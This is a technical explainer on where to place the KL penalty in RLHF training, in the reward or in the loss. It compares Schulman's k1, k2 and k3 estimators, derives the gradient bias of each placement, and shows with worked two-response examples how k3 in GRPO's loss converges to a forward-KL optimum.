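# KL Penalties in RLHF: In the Reward or in the Loss, and the Bias of Each

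## The KL penalty and the two places to put it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward function is usually a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics and code, it is often an automatic check of whether the answer is right, called a verifiable reward. Many implementations also keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

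An implementer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss as a separate term. In code, the two generally produce different updates, even though they look like two ways of writing the same formula.

### The objective

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model under training: the policy, written π. The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. For a prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes response y, and R(x, y) is that response's reward. Training is meant to maximise, on average over prompts,

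J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), with y sampled from π,

where

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], again with y sampled from π.

The quantity inside the last average is the log-ratio of a response. It is positive when the response is more likely under the policy than under the reference, and negative when it is less likely. The penalty coefficient β sets how heavily drift from the reference counts against reward.

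KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own samples, while forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's samples. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, reverse KL is 0.368 and forward KL is 0.511 (in natural-log units). If B's probability then falls to 0.001, reverse KL rises to 0.685 and can never exceed log 2, about 0.693, while forward KL rises to 2.76 and has no upper limit. The penalty for dropping responses that the reference would produce is therefore bounded under reverse KL but not under forward KL. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out training objectives of both kinds, but RLHF usually uses reverse KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the traditional reason, which is that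 reverse KL allows the policy to concentrate on a fairly narrow set of high-reward responses.

The main reason to penalize drift is that the reward model learned from a certain kind of text, and its scores mean little on text far from that. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. They also trained small models against a sentiment classifier, a reward they knew exactly, and found that policies allowed to drift further scored higher but produced less natural text. With no constraint, they wrote, the policy would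 produce incoherent continuations.

In that last result, the reward contained no modelling error for the policy to exploit, because the classifier was the stated goal. Optimizing for it without constraint still damaged the writing. Loss of language ability is therefore a separate concern from reward exploitation, and it remains one even when an exact checker replaces the reward model.

### From a reward to a gradient

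The optimiser needs the gradient of J with respect to the model's weights. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y)R(y). Only π(y) depends on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of R(y)∇π(y). The chain rule for logarithms gives ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the sum back into an average over samples:

∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π(y), called the score function, is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. To estimate the gradient, we sample some responses, multiply each one's score function by its reward, and average the results. We then take a step in that direction.

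The score function, ∇log π, averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This is because the sum of π∇log π equals the sum of ∇π, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always 1. Subtracting a constant b from the reward therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. The constant is called a baseline, and R − b is called the advantage. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline can make the gradient estimate less noisy.

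In the toy case, a single weight θ controls the policy through a logistic function, π(A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ is set so that π(A) = 0.9. The score function is then +0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and its average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the expected gradient is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5, and each response contributes 0.045, so the total is still 0.09.

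Algorithms differ mostly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), used in much early RLHF, trains a second large network to predict future reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward as the baseline, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards.

The derivation above assumed that R(y) is a fixed number for each response. Adding the penalty back breaks that assumption, because the log-ratio contains log π(y), which changes with the weights. Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through every recorded operation. This includes the log-ratio unless the code applies a stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch), which treats a computed number as a constant. For example, the derivative of θ × θ is 2θ, but the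 derivative of stop_gradient(θ) × θ is only θ, though both expressions have the same value. Automatic differentiation cannot pass a gradient through the sampling step under any setting, because it records which responses were sampled but not how a change in the weights would have changed which ones were sampled.

### Three estimates of one number

Nobody can compute KL(π‖π_ref) exactly for whole responses, since that would mean a sum over every possible text. For a single token an exact sum over the vocabulary is possible but costs a good deal of memory. So implementations estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens or responses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post, compared three formulas that the field still calls k1, k2 and k3. Write r for π_ref/π, evaluated at the sample. (This r is a probability ratio and has nothing to do with the reward.)

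Reverse KL is defined as the average of the plain log-ratio, k1 = −log r, over samples from the policy, so k1 has the correct mean. But it is noisy. KL divergence is never negative, while k1 is negative on every sample to which the reference assigns a higher probability than the policy does, so large positive and negative values have to cancel in the average.

Schulman's k2 = ½(log r)² squares the log-ratio, so no sample is negative and samples can't cancel each other out. Its mean is not exactly the KL divergence, but it belongs to a family of divergences that all agree to second order when two distributions are close. The error is therefore tiny for small drifts and grows with larger ones.

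To get an exact mean without the sign flips, Schulman used a control variate, a quantity with known mean zero added to an estimate to cancel some of its noise. If the policy gives some probability to everything the reference can write, the average of r over the policy's samples is the sum of π × π_ref/π, which is 1, so r − 1 averages to zero. Adding r − 1 to k1 gives k3 = r − 1 − log r. Because log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy and the reference give the sample the same probability.

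Schulman measured all three on two pairs of normal distributions with unit variance, one with means 0.1 apart and the other with means 1 apart. The table gives his results, with bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL, and adds the two-response case from above.

| Estimate | Means 0.1 apart (KL 0.005): bias; st. dev. | Means 1 apart (KL 0.5): bias; st. dev. | A and B at 0.9 and 0.1 (KL 0.368): bias; st. dev. |
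|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0; 20 | 0; 2 | 0; 1.79 |
| k2 | 0.002; 1.42 | 0.25; 1.73 | −0.23; 0.91 |
| k3 | 0; 1.42 | 0; 1.7 | 0; 1.83 |

When the drift is small, k3 is much less noisy than k1. In the 0.005 case, bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the true KL takes about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a KL of 0.5 the gain is small, with 400 samples for k1 and roughly 290 for k3. In the two-response case, k3 is slightly noisier than k1 because of response B, which is five times less likely under the policy than under the reference. There r is 5, k3 is 2.39, and k1 is −1.61. The ratio r has no upper limit, so k3 can be very large on samples that the policy rarely produces. In general, we can say little more than that k3 is usually less noisy than k1, although Schulman called it a strictly better estimator based on his Gaussian experiments.

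A cruder repair is to replace negative values of k1 with zero, as the open-source RLHF codebase AlpacaFarm does. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that this reduces variance but introduces bias. In the two-response case, the clipped estimate averages 0.529, while the true value is 0.368.

Schulman's post is about estimating the value of the KL, which he mentions is often just a diagnostic to plot during a reinforcement learning run. For that purpose, only the estimator's mean and variance matter.

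### The two placements in code

Treat each response as a single action, so that `logp` and `logp_ref` are its total log-probabilities under the policy and the reference. With KL in the reward, using k1:

```
k      = stop_gradient(logp - logp_ref)      # k1, now a constant
adv    = (R - beta * k) - baseline
loss   = -(stop_gradient(adv) * logp).mean()
```

With KL in the loss, using k3:

```
adv    = R - baseline
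log_r  = logp_ref - logp
k      = exp(log_r) - 1 - log_r              # k3, no stop_gradient
loss   = -(stop_gradient(adv) * logp).mean() + beta * k.mean()
```

In the first version the penalty is only a number. It makes a response look better or worse, and it reaches the weights by multiplying the score function, exactly as the reward does. In the second version the advantage contains no penalty at all, and automatic differentiation goes through the formula for k. *A Comedy of Estimators* writes the contribution of each sample to the gradient of J in these two forms, for any estimate k:

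KL in the reward: (R − βk − b) ∇log π

KL in the loss: (R − b) ∇log π − β ∇k

A penalty in the reward uses the value of k, while a penalty in the loss uses its gradient. Two formulas for k with the same average value can have quite different gradients, so a good estimate of the KL can still give a wrong gradient.

The two snippets differ in estimator as well as placement. Either estimator can go in either place, and people have tried both k3 in the reward and k1 in the loss. But k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss are the historical defaults, so a PPO run and a GRPO run with default settings differ in estimator, placement, and baseline.

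### How the defaults arose

The KL penalty is older than large language models. Control theorists had worked since the 2000s on "KL control", in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained recurrent networks on melodies and on text encodings of molecules, then fine-tuned them towards rules of music theory or desirable chemical properties, using a fixed copy of the original network as the prior. Their objective was expected reward divided by a constant c, minus reverse KL. Multiplying this by c gives the objective above, with c as β.

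They optimised it with variants of Q-learning (which learns the value of each possible next token) rather than a policy gradient, but the penalty was already part of the reward. At each step the agent received the task reward divided by c, plus log π_ref, minus log π. They also tried a simpler scheme without the last term, which only gave the agent more reward for tokens that were likely under the prior. The optimal policy under that scheme is deterministic and always picks the token with the highest value. The missing − log π term is the entropy bonus that Ziegler and colleagues later listed as one of the penalty's purposes.

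Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, trained with PPO. They replaced the reward by R − β log(π/π_ref), which is k1 in the reward. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer the measured KL to a target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were built on GPT-3 and kept the KL penalty in the reward. The reference was the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the penalty applied at every token. The stated purpose was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

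*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. GRPO saves memory and compute by dropping PPO's value network, which is typically about as large as the policy. The paper first describes PPO with the penalty in the reward, then adds the KL term directly to GRPO's loss, with the stated reason of "avoiding complicating the calculation of" the advantage. GRPO compares the rewards of a group of responses using their mean and standard deviation, and a penalty in the reward would affect both. The paper also switches the estimator from k1 to k3, citing Schulman, on the grounds that k3 is unbiased and guaranteed to be positive. Those properties concern k3's value, but training on the loss uses its gradient. The reported run set β to 0.04, sampled 64 responses per question, and made a single update on each batch.

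GRPO became the common choice for training reasoning models, and its penalty spread with it and is still used. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained an 800-million-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using GRPO with an additive k3 penalty and β = 0.001. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) likewise subtracts a per-token KL term outside the part of the objective that contains the advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, calls k3 in the loss a mistake that nearly every GRPO implementation makes, and recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt a correction.

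Putting k1 in the reward is also still done. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses it for distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher and the teacher replaces the reference. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn the penalty off altogether. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) links this omission to clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how far each update moves from the policy that generated the current batch. Clipping doesn't keep the policy close to the original model over a long run, so it is at best a partial substitute for the penalty.

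### Three things called bias

Discussions of these choices use the word "bias" for three different gaps, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Value bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the true KL divergence. When the samples come from the policy itself, k1 and k3 have no value bias, but k2 does.

Gradient bias is the gap between the expected gradient the code computes and the gradient of the stated objective J. It depends on both the estimator and its placement. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that differentiating through a KL estimate as a loss is generally incorrect, and they had found open-source projects and papers that did so. Neither kind of bias implies the other. For example, adding 7 to every value of k1 shifts the KL estimate by 7 but doesn't change the expected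 gradient in either placement, because in the reward the 7 multiplies a score function that averages to zero, and in the loss its derivative is zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) accordingly lists value and gradient in separate columns in its table of estimators.

The remaining gap is between the policy that training reaches and the policy that maximises J. A biased gradient doesn't always cause such a gap. If the whole gradient were half its correct size, its expected value would still be zero at the same policies, so training would only be slower. If only the KL part were halved, training would head for the best policy under β/2, which is sensible but isn't the optimum for the β that was chosen. Other distortions of the KL part don't match any value of β, and amount to training with a different penalty. Even with an unbiased gradient, a run can stop short of the optimum because it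 has finitely many steps, noisy samples and a network that cannot represent every distribution.

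## Which gradient each choice produces

Three estimators and two placements give six ways to implement the KL penalty. We treat a whole response as a single action, as in the code above, and assume that every sample comes from the current policy (on-policy sampling). We can then calculate each implementation's expected gradient exactly and compare it with the gradient of reverse KL.

The gradients below are for the penalty alone. Training descends them, scaled by β, so the penalty pushes down any weight whose gradient is positive.

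### The true gradient

For one prompt, reverse KL is the sum over responses of π log(π/π_ref). The policy appears twice in that expression, once as the probability of drawing the response and once inside the logarithm, so differentiating gives two sums:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ log(π/π_ref) ∇π + Σ π ∇log(π/π_ref).

The reference doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇log(π/π_ref) is the same as ∇log π. The sum on the right is therefore the average of the score function, which is zero. Writing ∇π as π∇log π in the remaining sum leaves

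∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π].

To estimate this from samples, multiply each response's score function by its log-ratio and average.

### What each placement keeps

The same product rule applies to any estimate k whose formula contains π:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two terms, ∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k∇log π]. The path-wise term, E[∇k], measures how the value of k changes at a fixed response when the weights change. The score-function term, E[k∇log π], measures how the policy's choice of responses changes. Tang and Munos base their warning about KL losses on this identity, and *A Comedy of Estimators* matches its two terms to the two placements of the penalty. KL in the loss keeps only the path-wise term, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. KL in the reward keeps only the score-function term, because the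 stop-gradient removes the path-wise term.

All three KL estimators are functions of the log-ratio, so by the chain rule the gradient of each estimator k is a number times the score function, ∇log π. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this to convert any KL loss into a reward penalty with the same gradient. Each of the six implementations (three estimators, each in the reward or the loss) can therefore be described by the number that multiplies the score function for each sample. This number is k itself when the penalty is in the reward, and the derivative of k with respect to log π when it is in the loss.

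### k1: right in the reward, empty in the loss

In the reward, the factor for k1 is log(π/π_ref), which is the factor in the true gradient. PPO's traditional penalty is therefore unbiased.

When the penalty is in the loss, the factor multiplying the score function is the derivative of log π − log π_ref with respect to log π, which is 1. Every response gets this same factor however likely it is under the reference, and since the score function averages to zero, so does the penalty's gradient. Adding β(log π − log π_ref) to a loss of −advantage × log π gives −(advantage − β) × log π plus a constant, so the penalty only lowers every advantage by β. Liu and colleagues describe this as the inverse of using a baseline, since subtracting β can increase the noise.

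### k2: right in the loss, wrong in the reward

The derivative of ½(log(π/π_ref))² with respect to log π is log(π/π_ref), so k2 in the loss has the correct factor. The estimator with a biased value gives an unbiased gradient. The match with k1 in the reward holds on every sample as well as on average, since both implementations multiply the same score function by the same number. (It fails when the code applies the loss separately to each token.)

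k2 is essentially the only loss of this kind that works. Suppose the loss is some function f of the log-ratio, and the policy can adjust the probability of each response freely. The factor is then f′, and the expected gradient is right for every policy only if f′ equals the log-ratio plus a constant. Integrating gives k2, plus some multiple of k1 (which contributes nothing on average) and a constant. Tang and Munos had suggested that k2 might be unique in this way. The same argument for the reward leaves only k1, plus a constant, and k2 in the reward fails the test because its factor is ½(log(π/π_ref))².

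Tang and Munos showed in June 2025 that k2's gradient is unbiased. They also pointed out that differentiating stop_gradient(log(π/π_ref)) × log π, which is k1 in the reward written as a separate loss, gives the same gradient. Liu and colleagues later presented the equivalence of k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as first proven in their October 2025 preprint. *VarGrad* (2020) contains an older, closely related result from variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to an intractable one. It builds a loss from the variance of the log-ratio under a fixed sampling distribution and proves that this loss has the gradient of the KL divergence when the samples come from the distribution being trained. Half that variance differs from the average of k2 only by half the squared mean log-ratio, and on-policy the gradient of that extra term averages to zero.

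### k3: a different divergence in the loss, a difference of two in the reward

With r = π_ref/π, the derivative of r − 1 − log r with respect to log π is 1 − r. The 1 averages away, which leaves

E[∇k3] = −E[r ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The ratio r converts an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference's, which gives the gradient of forward KL. Tang and Munos report the same finding when they write that k3 "incidentally minimizes" reverse KL, because they use "reverse KL" for what this report calls forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimators in the loss.

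When k3 is in the reward, its value, the log-ratio plus r − 1, multiplies ∇log π. On average, the log-ratio term gives the gradient of reverse KL, and the r − 1 term gives the negative gradient of forward KL. So k3 in the reward penalises reverse KL and, with equal weight, rewards an increase in forward KL.

The table lists the six combinations. Its last two columns give each combination's gradient in the two-response example, with respect to the logit of response A (the score that the softmax converts into A's probability).

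| Estimate and placement | Factor on ∇log π | Expected gradient | Policy 0.9/0.1, reference 0.5/0.5 | Policy 0.5/0.5, reference 0.9/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL (correct) | 0.198 | −0.549 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | zero | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the reward | ½(log(π/π_ref))² | ∇E[k2] minus reverse KL | −0.101 | −0.281 |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL (correct) | 0.198 | −0.549 |
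| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.202 | −0.149 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | forward KL | 0.400 | −0.400 |

### The two-response example

Take the policy at 0.9/0.1 and the reference at 0.5/0.5. The score function in A's logit is +0.1 when the sample is A and −0.9 when it is B, as before. The log-ratios are log 1.8 = 0.588 for A and log 0.2 = −1.609 for B, so the true gradient is

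0.9 × 0.588 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.609) × (−0.9) = 0.053 + 0.145 = 0.198.

It is positive, so the penalty lowers A's logit and moves the policy back towards the reference. With k3 in the loss, the factors are 1 − 0.556 = 0.444 for A and 1 − 5 = −4 for B:

0.9 × 0.444 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−4) × (−0.9) = 0.040 + 0.360 = 0.400.

The direction is right, and the push is about twice as strong as the stated objective calls for. With k3 in the reward, the factors are its values, 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B:

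0.9 × 0.143 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.391 × (−0.9) = 0.013 − 0.215 = −0.202.

Now the penalty raises A's logit, taking the policy further from the reference.

B is too rare, and k3 gives it a large penalty for being far from its reference probability. A penalty in the reward makes a response less likely, so B becomes rarer still. k1 gives B a value of −1.609, which acts as a bonus in the reward and makes B more likely. Negative values of k1 add noise to a KL estimate, but in the reward the sign of k1 distinguishes responses that the policy produces too often from those it produces too rarely.

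Putting k3 in the reward can also push the policy in the right direction. In the last column of the table, where the two distributions are swapped, A is too rare and B too common. k3 correctly penalises B more than A (0.809 against 0.212), so the gradient has the right sign, but only about a quarter of the right size. When the policy is close to the reference, the forward and reverse gradients are nearly equal and almost cancel. For a policy of 0.55/0.45 and an even reference, they are 0.0500 and 0.0497, so k3 in the reward gives −0.0003. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to correct small drifts, and at larger ones it can push the policy toward or away from the reference, depending on the two distributions. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, language models trained this way collapsed.

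*What Broke & Why* recommends putting the KL in the reward instead of the loss. This advice is sound for k1, the estimator that document names. But moving the k3 term of an existing GRPO implementation into the reward replaces a usable gradient with one that may point the wrong way.

### Getting the correct gradient out of k3

Using k3 in both places restores the gradient, because the path-wise and score-function terms then add up to the whole product rule. On each sample the two factors sum to

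(r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r) = −log r = log(π/π_ref),

and in the example −0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198. This requires the same β in both places and no rescaling of the advantage. *A Comedy of Estimators* proposes this repair for any estimator with an unbiased value. It works for k1 too, with a factor of log(π/π_ref) + 1. The extra 1 averages to zero, but near the reference it is much larger than the log-ratio and accounts for nearly all of the noise. k2 is an exception because its value is biased. Putting k2 in both places gives the true gradient of E[k2], 0.097 in the example, which isn't the gradient of reverse KL.

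Another repair keeps k3 for reporting and k2 for learning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes such an option in verl, an open-source training library, under the name "k3+". One way to write it is

```
k = k2 + stop_gradient(k3 - k2)     # value of k3, gradient of k2
```

When the program evaluates this line, the two copies of k2 cancel, so k has the value of k3. The stop-gradient treats the bracketed term as a constant during differentiation, so only k2's gradient remains. Both the logged KL and the penalty's gradient are therefore unbiased.

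*A Comedy of Estimators* also checked its theory numerically, on a model of binary sequences small enough to compute the exact gradient. Each digit's probability depended on how many ones came before it, and the test used 200 trials of 1,000 sampled sequences each. k1 in the reward had low gradient bias. k3 had high bias and high variance both in the reward and in the loss, while k1 in the loss had less variance but was still badly biased.

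### Is k3 in the loss a mistake?

Forward KL is a reasonable regulariser. Like reverse KL, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference, and minimising it moves the policy back toward the reference. Tang and Munos call its appearance in k3 a bug, but they mention concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues that also found it there and treated it as one design among others.

Their argument uses the control variate. The estimate

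k_λ = log(π/π_ref) + λ(r − 1)

has the right average for every value of λ. k1 has λ = 0 and k3 has λ = 1. As an estimate of the KL, λ affects only the noise. In the loss, however, the expected gradient is λ times the gradient of forward KL, because the log-ratio contributes nothing. All the regularisation comes from a term whose purpose was to reduce variance. In the example, λ = 0, 1 and 2 give estimates with the same average of 0.368 and gradients of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With λ = −1 the average is still 0.368, and the gradient is −0.4, which drives the policy away from the reference.

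This shows that reasoning about k3 as an estimator of reverse KL could not have justified the choice of penalty. Forward KL may still be a good penalty, and a practitioner who wants it can get exactly that by using k3 in the loss, on-policy, with β as its weight. But GRPO's stated objective contains reverse KL, and once a reward is also present, the two divergences lead to different final policies.

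Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a bandit problem with 100 actions and no text. They drew the starting policy and the reference at random and repeated every experiment 100 times. As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct gradient estimate kept falling, while the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off at the size of their bias. They then minimised the penalty without a reward, using four samples per update. The correct estimate reduced the reverse KL, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose, which they attribute to random drift caused by zero-mean noise.

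### Strong on average, weak on most samples

That slower descent is compatible with the two-response example, where k3 in the loss had twice the correct gradient. So is Liu and colleagues' description of k3 as a weaker regulariser than k2 where the policy exceeds the reference. We can see this by looking at single samples, where the comparison is between log(π/π_ref) for k2 and 1 − π_ref/π for k3.

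| π/π_ref | log(π/π_ref), correct | 1 − π_ref/π, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99.00 |

When the ratio r = π_ref/π is near 1, the two factors nearly agree, so Liu and colleagues describe k3's factor as a first-order approximation of the correct one, with an error of about ½(r − 1)². This is consistent with k3 giving the exact gradient of forward KL, because forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the distributions are close. When r is far from 1, k3's factor is too small for responses that the policy overproduces and too large for those it underproduces. For overproduced responses, the factor never exceeds 1, so a response 100 times too common gets hardly more correction than one 10 times too common. For underproduced responses,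 it grows in proportion to r, while the correct factor grows only logarithmically.

Liu and colleagues expect overproduced responses to matter late in training, when the policy has raised the probability of its favoured responses well above the reference. Most of the policy's samples are overproduced responses, and k3 in the loss pushes less than it should on each of them.

k3's average gradient can still be larger than the correct one because of samples that the policy makes less likely than the reference does. In the example at 0.9/0.1, B supplies 90 percent of k3's expected gradient (0.36 of 0.40) and 73 percent of the correct one, although only one sample in ten is a B. The next table shows the same example as the policy moves away from an even reference, along with the chance that a group of eight samples contains no B.

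| π(A) | True gradient | k3 in the loss, gradient | Groups of eight with no B | Variance of log(π/π_ref) | Variance of 1 − π_ref/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.8% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 43% | 0.43 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.490 | 92% | 0.21 | 24.3 |

At 0.99, k3's expected gradient is more than ten times the correct one, but the excess comes from groups that contain a B, and 92 in 100 groups of eight contain none. In groups without a B, the average gradient is 0.0049 with k3 and 0.0068 with the correct factor, so the penalty is about 28 percent too weak. In groups with a single B, the average is 6.1 with k3 and 0.49 with the correct factor. With k3 in the loss, most updates would therefore apply too weak a penalty, and a few would apply a very large correction. If the training code also caps the size of each gradient, as much of it does, the cap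 shrinks the large corrections but not the small ones, which makes the penalty weaker in practice than its expected gradient suggests.

The expected gradient can also be smaller in magnitude than the correct one. With the policy at 0.5/0.5 and the reference at 0.9/0.1, k3 in the loss gives −0.400, where the correct value is −0.549. Here the policy produces the overproduced response half the time, so the ceiling on k3's factor affects half of all samples, and there are no rare responses to offset it. Because k3 in the loss is weaker than the correct penalty for some pairs of distributions and stronger for others, changing β cannot turn one penalty into the other.

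### The noise in each gradient

The last two columns of the table above show how much the factor varies from sample to sample. For k3 in the loss, Liu and colleagues identify that variance with a known quantity. Since r averages to 1,

Var[1 − r] = E[(r − 1)²] = Σ π_ref²/π − 1,

which is the chi-square divergence of the reference from the policy, χ²(π_ref‖π). It divides by π, so it becomes very large when the policy has nearly abandoned something that the reference still produces. In the example, it rises from 1.78 to 24.3 as B's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Over the same range the variance of the log-ratio falls from 0.43 to 0.21, because its extreme values grow slowly while the samples that carry them become rarer.

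Liu and colleagues state that, for normal distributions, k3 has finite variance exactly when the policy's variance exceeds half the reference's. The chi-square divergence is finite under the same condition. A language model chooses from a finite set of tokens and gives each a nonzero probability, so its chi-square divergence over responses of limited length is always finite. It can still be very large, and reinforcement learning tends to increase it by narrowing the policy.

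Each factor multiplies a score function, so the variance of the gradient differs somewhat from the variance of the factor. At 0.99, the standard deviation of a one-sample gradient is 4.8 with k3 in the loss and 0.38 with k2, or 9.8 and 8.5 times their respective means. Relative to its size, k3's gradient is therefore not much harder to estimate, at least with two responses. But at equal β, it adds over twelve times as much noise to the update, on top of the noise from the reward.

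k1 in the loss is noisy in a different way. Its factor never varies, but the score function does, and there is no signal to set against it. At 0.55/0.45, a one-sample gradient has a standard deviation of 0.50, about ten times the correct gradient of 0.050. Multiplied by a β of 0.001 this would be negligible beside the noise from a reward of 0 or 1. Multiplied by a β of 1 it would be comparable.

Liu and colleagues suggest penalties with bounded factors when stability matters more than keeping to KL. Their example, from the MiniMax-01 model, uses the factor π − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1. This factor comes from minimising the squared difference between the two probabilities, so the penalty optimises a different objective from KL. It also cannot work on whole responses, because the probability of any particular long text is so close to zero that the factor vanishes.

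Whole responses are a problem for k3 too, for the opposite reason. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.01, meaning that the policy makes each token about one percent less likely, on average, than the reference does. The log-ratio of the response is −5, which is also its factor with k2 in the loss. The ratio π_ref/π is e⁵, or about 148, so the factor with k3 in the loss is about 1 − 148 = −147.

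## The policy that training converges to

Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. For one prompt, their combined expected gradient is

E[(R − βg) ∇log π],

where g is the factor on the score function for the chosen estimator and placement. Suppose the model can set the probability of every response freely. The gradient is then zero only if R − βg has the same value, c, for every response, because otherwise the update would move probability from responses with a lower value to responses with a higher one. Solving that condition for π gives the final policy.

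### The two optima

With k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, g is the log-ratio. The condition R − β log(π/π_ref) = c gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer of J. Physicists call π* the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the result on their own.

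With k3 in the loss, g = 1 − π_ref/π. Writing λ for c + β turns the condition into R + βπ_ref/π = λ, and so

π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)).

Every probability must be positive, so λ must exceed the highest reward, R_max. As λ rises, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily, and it equals one at a single λ between R_max and R_max + β. There is usually no formula for that λ, but a binary search finds it quickly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the same distribution in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by maximising expected reward minus β times forward KL. Using k3 in the loss therefore biases the gradient so that training converges to the exact optimum of this forward-KL objective instead of the intended one.

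### One right answer and one wrong

For a prompt with one right answer (R = 1) and one wrong answer (R = 0), each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference, the intended objective gives the wrong answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1/β)). Under forward KL, λ equals ½(1 + β + √(1 + β²)). At β = 0.1, λ ≈ 1.0525, so the wrong answer has a probability of 0.05/λ ≈ 0.0475 and the right one 0.05/(λ − 1) ≈ 0.9525.

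| β | Wrong answer, intended objective | Wrong answer, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³³% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

At β = 0.1, the intended optimal policy gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 samples, while a policy trained with k3 in the loss gives it about once in 21.

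The difference comes from how quickly each penalty grows as the wrong answer becomes rare. To balance a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1, the factors of the two answers must differ by 10. With the correct penalty, the factor is a logarithm, so the odds of the right answer must grow by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With k3 in the loss, the factor contains the plain ratio π_ref/π, so the difference reaches 10 once the wrong answer is about 10.5 times rarer than in the reference. In general, the intended optimum reduces a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward gap divided by β, while at the forward-KL optimum that factor grows only linearly. With rewards of 0 and 1, forward KL leaves wrong answers with a total probability just below β times their share in the reference.

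Both policies approach the reference as β grows, and the reference restricted to its highest-reward answers as β shrinks. In this example they differ most near β = 0.3, by about nine percentage points.

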